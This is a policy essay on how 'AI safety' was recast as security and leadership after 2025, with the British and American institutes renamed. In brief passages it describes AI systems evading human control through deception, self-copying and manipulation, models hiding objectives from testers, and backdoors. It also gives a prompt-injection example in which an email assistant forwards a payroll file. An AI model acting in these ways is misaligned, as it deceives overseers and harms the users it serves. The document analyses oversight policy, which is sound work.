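# Rewording AI safety as security, reliability and American leadership after 2025

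## What "AI safety" meant, and what Vance said in Paris

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, including harm that nobody intended. It began as a research field. From 2023 governments also used the name for a policy agenda of testing what the most capable models could do in the wrong hands or on their own, and getting developers to act on the results. On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, the US Vice President, told an international summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute within the week, and the United States renamed its own that June. Many people who had argued for testing and oversight as safety measures began to argue for them as national security, as reliability, or as a way for America to stay ahead of China. How much changed besides the wording depends on what "AI safety" had covered.

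### What the word covered by the end of 2024

"AI safety" covered a wide range of harms. Some were accidents, such as a hospital's triage software giving a sick patient low priority because its training data held few patients like her. Others were bias and harmful content, such as a hiring tool that marks down women or a chatbot that produces abuse and false news. The most severe were catastrophes, which might happen if someone used a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or if people lost control of a system and could no longer correct, stop or direct it.

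President Joe Biden put nearly all of this into one executive order on 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in the Federal Register, opens by listing fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation among the harms of irresponsible use, along with lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. Making AI "safe and secure" was one of the order's eight principles, and discrimination came under another, on equity and civil rights. But the order's definition of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, covered discriminatory outputs along with unforeseen behaviour and misuse. A critic of the equity agenda therefore had some grounds for treating the order as a single package.

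Governments took up the word that same week. On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* held developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) especially responsible for testing them, in particular to prevent "misuse and issues of control". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that part of the talks, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. According to the UK government's founding paper, the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. It would test models before and after release, according to Carter's *UK Launches “World’s First” AI Safety Institute*,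 for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

### Safety, security and reliability

A handrail is a safety measure because it guards against accidental falls. A lock on the front door is a security measure because it guards against burglars. An alarm clock is reliable if it rings every morning at the set time.

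Applied to AI, safety means preventing harm from the system, whether or not anyone intended it. Security means protection against people who attack or misuse the system, and against threats to the state. Reliability means that the system consistently does what its makers specified.

Safety usually means preventing accidents, while security means preventing deliberate harm. An engineer can estimate the rate of accidents from how a product has behaved so far, but a security tester has to guess what a clever attacker, who will have read about the last defence, will try next.

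Many cases involve both safety and security. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant access to its staff's email. A fraudster sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the payroll file, and the assistant forwards it because it does not reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from the text it is processing. This is a security failure because a fraudster exploited the weakness, and also a safety failure because nobody built the weakness in on purpose and an innocent email with unlucky wording could trigger the same behaviour.

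Loss of control is hard to classify by intent, because there may be no human adversary. Biden's order listed it alongside hostile acts, defining a class of dangerous models by what they could do, such as help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A 2025 ministerial statement to the UK Parliament distinguished more explicitly between malicious people who misuse models and dangers that come "from the models themselves". Defining security as protection against hostile people leaves out the second kind of danger, unless the model counts as a hostile party.

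Reliability doesn't cover all of safety either, because a reliable system can be unsafe when its specification is wrong. If the owner of the alarm clock needs to wake at six but sets it for seven by mistake, it will ring at seven every day. AISI, the British testing institute, describes its alignment research as a question of how reliably AI systems "behave as intended". That is a broader standard than reliability in the narrow sense, since the clock does what its owner specified but not what its owner intended.

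### The orders of January 2025

Biden's order imposed some requirements on companies. Section 4.2, headed "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI", relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Secretary to require companies to report their plans for training the most powerful models, who held the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies were to report any findings on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real events, and a model's possible self-replication.

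The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. Such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical peak. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model.

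Donald Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 items listed in his administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and did not mention AI.

Trump gave his reasons for the AI decision three days later in a replacement order, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, as far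 as the law allowed. The word "safe" appears only once in the new order, in the title of Biden's order.

The administration argued that Biden had overreached. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), a White House fact sheet issued with the new order, called the old requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". It argued that government control over AI development would stifle private innovation and so endanger the American lead, and that American AI had to be free of "engineered social agendas". It also claimed continuity with Trump's first term, with some justification, since he had signed an order on American leadership in AI in 2019.

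The argument has a real basis, because Biden's order was broad, covering hiring, housing, health care and government purchasing. It is weaker against the reporting duty, which applied only to very large models and computing clusters. The fact sheet does not name a company or project that the duty had delayed.

The vocabulary of 2025 was not new either. Biden had referred to security and reliability in the headings of his order, and to letting the United States "lead in AI". But he wrote that leadership is not measured solely by technological advances and also includes building safeguards and promoting them abroad. Trump's order kept the word "leadership" but left out the link to safeguards.

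### Vance's speech, passage by passage

The Paris meeting was the AI Action Summit, co-hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India. Vance spoke for about 15 minutes. The word "safety" occurs five times in the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), and Vance never defined it.

Vance mentioned AI safety within a minute of starting his speech. He said he was not there to talk about it, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity, which presented the two as alternatives. He then associated safety with timidity by complaining that conferences on new technology tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk averse". He went on to make four commitments: American AI would remain the world's gold standard, the administration would resist excessive regulation, AI would be free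 of ideological bias, and its growth would favour workers.

Vance then turned to European rules, where he still accepted one meaning of safety. He wanted the internet to be "a safe place" and agreed that governments should stop predators from reaching children. He saw stopping adults from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation as quite different, and he said the European Union's Digital Services Act did this. He also argued that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, imposes endless compliance costs on small firms and that some simply block European users. Whether this second complaint is right does not depend on one's view of free speech.

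The best-known line comes next, in a passage about electricity. Vance said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, from reliable power plants to chip factories. He presented safety as a kind of talk, in contrast to industrial work. He used "reliable" three times in the speech, each time to describe the power supply, and he never asked whether the models themselves would be reliable.

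Vance also said that the firms demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those that already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he argued, governments ought to ask whom the rules would benefit. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules serve the firms they regulate. A fixed compliance cost that is a nuisance to a large firm may put a small one out of business, so the large firm can gain from a rule that it also has to obey.

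This is a fair question to ask of any proposal, and Biden had shared the worry. In his order, he promised to keep the market open to small developers and to watch dominant firms' control of chips, computing power and data. But the reporting duty that Trump had just revoked does fairly well on Vance's test, because its threshold put the burden on the largest developers and spared the start-ups and graduate students Vance had said he would not snuff out. However, a fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper.

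Vance turned next to ideological bias. He said governments, businesses and nonprofit organisations had pushed "ahistorical social agendas" through AI, and he recalled image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He did not use the word "safety" here, but he had just discussed safety rules, and a listener could easily take the two as one complaint. Biden had also objected to "bias", but he meant a system that treats some groups worse than others. Vance meant nearly the opposite, a system whose makers have tuned it to promote a view, and some of that tuning had been an attempt to cure bias in Biden's sense.

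Vance came closest to the AI safety agenda he had just dismissed when he discussed authoritarian governments. He said hostile regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. The administration would safeguard American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities that threaten everyone. Citing subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, he warned the other delegations that partnering with such regimes lets them get inside a country's information infrastructure and seize it. Vance treated theft and misuse as national security concerns, but they had been part of AI safety at Bletchley and in Biden's order, which required companies to report how they protected their model weights.

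Vance closed by recalling that, the day before, he had held the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits the security view because the danger of a sword depends entirely on who holds it. It leaves out AI systems that cause harm even in the right hands, and Vance did not mention accidents or loss of control anywhere in the speech. He did add that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window, but focus matters".

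Sympathetic readers disagreed about what the speech meant. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an analysis from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, took it as a rejection of European precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new things without prior approval. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that a plausible reading was that Vance would accept light safety rules, if any, provided that they aimed at the most extreme risks and that Big Tech did not capture them. Brundage admitted that he was reading between the lines. He inferred the focus on extreme risks from the fact that Vance had played down the others, which is weak evidence that Vance would support rules on extreme ones. Still, this reading was useful to advocates who wanted to keep working with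 the administration.

Britain declined to sign the summit's joint declaration. According to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, a government spokesman said the text had not sufficiently addressed national security and the challenge AI poses to it. He insisted that the decision had nothing to do with the United States.

### Five points for judging dilution

Changing the words for an agenda is relabelling. Dilution is a loss of content that goes with it, and a name alone cannot reveal it in either direction, since an institute may drop "safety" from its title and run the same tests on the same models. Five things are open to checking:

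- Hazards covered. Do officials still look for accidents, bias and loss of control, or only for weapons and cyberattacks?
- Legal force. Is anybody obliged to do anything, and on what authority?
- Access to models. Can outside testers examine a system before its release, and how thoroughly?
- Publication of findings. Does the public learn what the testers found, or do only ministers and companies?
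- Money and staff. An institute with a wide remit and no engineers has lost most of what matters.

Any of these points can change without the others. The British institute never had the legal power to demand access to models and depended on companies' consent. Biden's order required American companies to give test results to the government, but did not generally require them to publish the results.

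By these measures, the January orders made two large changes. They removed the list of hazards that Biden had written into federal policy, including discrimination and the evasion of human control, and they revoked the instruction to make companies report. Neither order mentions the American AI Safety Institute, its access to models, its publications or its budget. Renaming the institute did not cause the loss of legal force, since Trump had revoked the reporting duty months before his administration changed the name.

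## What changed when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

### The announcement of 14 February 2025

Britain renamed the institute three days after Vance's speech. Axios (2025) reported the plan a day before Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, announced it on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and defence leaders. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would research crime with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

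Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. These claims are hard to reconcile with the sentence about bias, because an institute that stops examining bias has changed its work, unless it had never seriously examined bias. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle suggested that it had not, describing the new name as a better match for the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

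He also wrote that day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) told her that the name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports remedies for discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely. Neither, as he described them, involved testing frontier models for bias. His letter also contained an instruction that widened the institute's work: it was to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. (Anyone can download the weights of an open model.)

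### What the institute stopped doing

Kyle's "always" does not fit the institute's first year. In the institute's founding paper of November 2023, the UK government named four areas for early evaluations: abilities that help criminals and attackers, impacts on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. The societal area covered psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions. Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, joined to lead the work on societal impacts.

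The institute also did some research on bias. The AI Safety Institute (2024) published an experiment in which researchers invented teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model act as each one's friend and recommend a career. They then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations to see whether the advice changed. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, those figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose careers because different advice could lead to different earnings, a measurable harm. They also repeated an earlier academic study of image generators and found that newer models produced better images but still reproduced the stereotypes.

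Hogarth's claim is stronger if it is about emphasis. The founding paper put both safety and security in scope, and argued that only governments could run some national security tests because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Misuse came first on the institute's agenda in February 2024, with one workstream on chemical and biological risks and another on cyber risks. Bias was part of the programme but not its main focus.

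It was odder for Kyle to disown free speech, because none of the four areas of 2023 concerned what people should be allowed to say. The nearest were tests of whether models could help run disinformation campaigns, and possible research on filter bubbles. Kyle was mostly denying that the institute did a job nobody had given it, though Vance had just accused European regulators of doing that job.

AISI's later remit appears in a description of its research that dates from Adam Beaumont's time as interim director, a post he held in December 2025. The description gives examples of research areas, so leaving a topic out is weaker evidence that it falls outside the remit than explicitly excluding it would be.

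| Hazard | Remit in 2023 and early 2024 | Remit after February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Covered | Covered |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cyber-criminality in general | Covered, with a new team |
| Loss of control | Covered | Covered, as alignment, control and autonomy |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Covered | Covered, as "human influence" |
| Bias and discrimination | Covered | Excluded, and left to other programmes |
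| Privacy, trust in institutions | Covered | Absent from the listed areas |

The institute dropped work only from its societal programme, and it kept that programme's research on persuasion. It later published a large experimental study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. It also added an area called societal resilience, on how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors.

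The critics of February 2025 were right about bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, who said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it was dropping from the agency's work. Kyle's letter to Onwurah partly answered this, but a fund for remedies does not replace a team that can obtain a new model and test whether it steers poorer children away from diplomacy.

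### Loss of control under the new name

Some readers thought the institute had dropped loss of control as well. Meyer (2025), in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for AI "running amok". Ministers did not mention the subject in the press release, but Kyle did in his Munich speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic".

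The record since then supports the speech. AISI's research areas include alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control (how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned) and autonomy. Under autonomy, its researchers study whether models can do their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and otherwise evade attempts to control them. The founding paper listed much the same abilities under loss of control in 2023. AISI also says it is putting more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers. A smaller scheme used the word "security" broadly. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the institute offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, for work that included protecting critical systems from failure as well as preventing misuse.

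The clearest evidence is a letter that the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July 2026. He had it published on 30 November as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and read parts of it aloud to a parliamentary committee that afternoon. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), posted by one of the MPs who questioned him, the directors wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported,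 and that they had no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

An institute concerned only with hostile people would have had little reason to write to the Prime Minister about this. The letter gives the directors' judgement rather than an experimental result, and they openly acknowledged their uncertainty. But when the institute changed its name, it dropped the mildest hazards from its agenda and kept the most extreme.

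### Legal force, access and publication

The institute had no legal power over companies before it was renamed, and nearly two years later it still had none. The founding paper gave it no responsibility for release decisions, and Kyle told the Munich conference that testing was "not a barrier to market access". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called for four international guardrails, one of which was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. He also promised to pass a cyber security bill that sets duties for essential services, data centres and IT providers, but his office did not describe any duty in it to submit models for testing.

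The institute seems to have kept its access to models. Its staff had begun testing models before release by early 2024. According to the later description, they have pre-deployment access to leading models, and their close work with companies lets them see how those companies develop AI. The AI Security Institute also announced an expanded research agreement with Google DeepMind. On the day of the renaming, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations. None of these statements includes the number of models tested or the time allowed for each, so they don't show whether access grew.

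The depth of an institute's access to models matters as much as whether it has access. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model without one. They want outside testers to examine models' internal workings as well as their answers. If they are right, an institute could keep its current access and still be unable to rule out the loss-of-control risks it was set up to look for. Companies that allow testing may also restrict what is published. Liam Byrne, the MP who posted the transcript, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published work.

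The institute published selectively even before it was renamed. In 2024 it kept the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not game the tests, and it planned to publish only some results. Kyle's instruction to test models from every country seemed to restrict publication further, because he said in Munich that Britain could share those results with allies but not discuss them publicly. But the institute has published some of them. In 2026 it compared open and closed models on hacking tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing open models also doesn't require the developer's consent, since anyone can download and examine them.

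### Money and staff

In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had about two dozen researchers and reported that it aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. The institute now reports more than 100 technical staff. Much of this growth was planned under the old name, so it can't be credited to the renaming, but the renaming did not stop it.

The government planned to cut the institute's budget, then announced more money for it. DSIT (2025), the department that houses the institute, published spending plans in October 2025 that gave it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. The stated purpose was to maintain current operations, but the plans cut annual funding by 9% before inflation. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for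 the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards. The Treasury did not say over what period the institute would receive the money. If it covered the same four years as the earlier plan, it would raise the annual budget by half.

The Treasury listed this money under "AI Security", beside £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will look for software vulnerabilities and £60 million for cyber defence. The institute's share was a little under 30% of the total. This is some support for the idea that the word "security" helps attract public money, though most of the money went to programmes about attackers and diseases.

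### The turn towards defence, and what the name may have protected

In a statement by Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, the AI Now Institute (2025), a New York research group critical of the AI industry, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. Khlaaf argued that such models are themselves a security risk, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the prospect of the AI Security Institute investigating this, but feared that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" would clear systems for military use before they were ready. She thought proper evaluation had to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

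The institute's published work does not support the fear that it would be a rubber stamp. Kyle told Onwurah that the defence laboratory's role was to help assess the "dual-use" scientific abilities of models, meaning abilities that serve both research and weapons. Such assessments concern what a model could do for an attacker. The founding paper also ruled out certifying any system as safe. Beaumont came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but security officials were not new to the institute. In 2023 the government had described the institute's advisory board as including heavyweights from national security.

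Khlaaf's other points have held up better. The institute's list of research areas doesn't include whether a model is dependable enough for the armed forces to use, so the testing she called for still doesn't clearly fall within its work. The government also announced the renaming in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A different unit negotiated that agreement, but a government that wants a company's investment and depends on its goodwill for access to its models has reasons to be polite about what its testers find.

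The reply to the critics is that the new name protected the institute, and that changing one word was worth it to keep the work going. The institute's access depended on companies that were mostly American, at a time when "safety" had become an awkward word in Washington. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reported, within about a week of the British announcement, that the Trump administration was set to gut the American institute. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, came close to this argument when he told MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on".

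It is plausible that Kyle had Washington in mind, but hard to prove. He did not give this as a reason in Munich or in his letter. The evidence is circumstantial: the timing, his choice of bias and free speech as the subjects to rule out, and changes of wording on the institute's website. According to Tech Brew, Politico found those changes and matched them to themes in Vance's speech. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, treats the renaming and the refusal to sign the Paris declaration as parts of an alignment with American priorities.

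The institute kept its access to companies' models after the name change, but the companies also still wanted people with secret knowledge of weapons to test them. Its funding did not rise until October 2026, when the threat was much easier to see, so an institute with "safety" in its title might have won the same increase. In November, Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

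### The network, the summits and the countries that kept "safety"

Other bodies dropped "safety" from their names without adopting "security". In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco, to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". A year later the members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator. MLex's trade press report on the change was titled *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

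All ten members remained, including the United States. In 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. It advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping results comparable. This guidance on how to measure is useful and fits the new name well, but it doesn't settle which dangers are worth measuring, which the old name had at least begun to indicate.

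The AI summits also dropped "safety" from their titles. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023, France the AI Action Summit in 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in 2026. Seth and Sankarapu see these titles and the renamed institutes as part of a shared shift away from treating pre-release testing for catastrophic risk as the main public concern, although they allow that each change had its own cause. Their reading fits the summits but fits Britain's institute less well, because the institute's remit narrowed towards catastrophic risk and away from everyday harms.

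Singapore and Canada were among the countries that kept "safety" in their institutes' names. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute both published papers around the time of the Seoul meeting, Singapore's on testing whole systems rather than bare models and Canada's on how much evaluators should disclose. The French member of the network is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. American officials still belong to the network alongside "safety" institutes, which suggests that the word did not in itself prevent countries from working with Washington. This does not show how keeping the word would have affected Britain's access to unreleased models.

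British ministers have gone back to using the term "AI safety". The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), a notice from September, refers to the country's leadership on "AI safety and security". In November Burnham put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, during which he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on the subject. He has asked the AI Security Institute to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

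## The American institute's three names

Britain changed one word in its institute's title and kept the initials, but the United States has replaced its institute's whole name twice. The office, which has always been part of NIST in the Commerce Department, was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The first renaming came with a new mission. The second left the mission almost unchanged, but by then officials had made other, more important changes to the institute.

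### Revised terms for partners, and a name that came to nothing

Officials changed the institute's vocabulary before its name. In March 2025 the magazine Wired reported that NIST had sent revised terms to the institute's research consortium of companies, universities and non-profit organisations. The new terms dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills expected of members. They asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness, two phrases from Trump's January order. According to Wired, NIST also removed work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin, and asked one group for testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

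These deletions affected some kinds of research more than others. The agreement no longer covered studies of whether a model marks down women's job applications, because "ideological bias" meant what Vance had complained about in Paris, not discrimination. Researchers who tested whether models could help with biological weapons could continue under another heading.

In May the institute's new name nearly kept the word "safety". The Axios article *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* cited two people who expected the change within days. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the agency kept largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. The institute needed political support at the time. It had narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, it had not been included in the American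 delegation to Paris, and the administration was proposing to shrink NIST's budget. It did have supporters in both parties.

The draft name combined "leadership" with "safety", as many advocates of testing were then trying to do. Somebody in the administration evidently thought the combination could work, but within weeks the Commerce Department had settled on "standards and innovation" instead. The reason is unclear, and a draft that one person saw is weak evidence of what the whole department wanted.

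### Lutnick's statement and the new mission

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

This was an odd charge against the institute, which tested models by agreement with their makers and could not censor or regulate anyone. In the same statement, Lutnick gave national security as the main reason the new centre would test models. His complaint makes more sense if he meant Biden's executive order, whose reporting requirement was based on a defence law.

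*Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes the two premises of the old institute's mission, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The table compares the paper's summary of the old institute's core missions with the tasks that Lutnick gave CAISI.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, from June 2025 |
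|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Standard metrics for frontier AI, and the science of testing for safety | Guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems |
| Hazards | Safety in general | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Foreign models | Not among the core missions | Abilities and adoption of adversaries' systems, their weaknesses, hidden behaviour and foreign influence |
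| Other governments | Work with partners abroad on reducing risk | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and ensure American dominance of international standards |
| Industry | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary agreements and standards, as industry's main point of contact in government |

"Demonstrable" is the most important new word in the text. Evaluators can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software by giving it a program and checking the output, but no such test can show that people will lose control of a system that has not been built. For that risk, they can only look for warning signs in present models, such as attempts to deceive testers, and argue from those. The words "such as" in the mission leave room for this work, but an official could cite "demonstrable" as a reason to refuse to fund it.

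Two of CAISI's six tasks concern the AI systems of adversaries. One is to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger, and for "other covert, malicious behavior". Lutnick assigned this search only for foreign systems, though he also told the centre to find vulnerabilities in American ones. That split follows the security view, in which hidden behaviour is something an enemy puts there. American systems could have hidden behaviours too, either because an intruder tampered with the training data or because training produced a goal that nobody intended.

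The clause on foreign regulation reversed the institute's role in diplomacy. Its staff had worked with other governments on reducing risk, and Lutnick now wanted them to protect American companies from other governments' rules. He did not want them to withdraw from diplomacy, and they stayed in the international network of institutes. The administration still held this position on 23 September 2026, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council about American work on testing models and argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation.

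A single point of contact for industry resembles a proposal OpenAI made in March 2025. According to Carvão and colleagues, the company wanted the government to reimagine the institute as a "front door" through which AI developers could deal with federal agencies. They read the renaming as a choice of speed over scrutiny. They also classified 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI action plan, and found that close to 94% of civil society submissions focused on public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of those from large technology companies favoured faster development. Because respondents chose to comment, these figures describe organised opinion better than public opinion. The criticism of the institute's mission does not depend on these figures. Carvão and colleagues argue that security risks are easier to document and measure, and that an institute that looks only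 at those may miss other risks.

### Testing continued, and more companies signed up

Observers expected CAISI to turn from safety to acceleration, as Axios recalled in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but its staff kept testing models. They published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. In April 2026, according to NIST, they evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. They signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and an AI evaluation agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing.

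In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI evaluate their models before and after public release and do related research. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, under Biden, and CAISI renegotiated both to match Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan. The new agreements raised the number of developers that had agreed to pre-deployment testing by the American government from two to five, less than a year after "safety" was removed from the institute's name.

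That is hard to reconcile with the fear that the renaming would end the work, but it does not show that the new name persuaded the companies to take part. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering closer oversight of AI, perhaps including approval of new models before release, and a company that fears compulsory oversight would find a voluntary agreement attractive. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, described the purpose as "rigorous measurement science" that would help explain the national security implications of frontier AI.

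The total number of evaluations is easier to find than the number done before release. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a report on a small news site, put the published total at more than 40 by early June 2026. That total must include tests of models already on the market, such as DeepSeek's, so it does not measure pre-deployment testing.

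### The instruction to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. He gave this job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but not to CAISI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the same order required CAISI's parent agency, NIST, and other bodies to write a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models.

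A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. The Standing named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who gave the instruction. Companies would keep submitting models, but most of the results would stay inside the government.

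There is a case for some secrecy. Reporting that a certain model can break into well-defended networks helps criminals choose which model to try first, and a developer may be more willing to share an unreleased product if its weaknesses stay private. But the reported pause covered all of CAISI's public reports on models, and many findings carry no such risk. If an AI agent is easy to trick into leaking its user's files, the businesses about to buy it most need to know.

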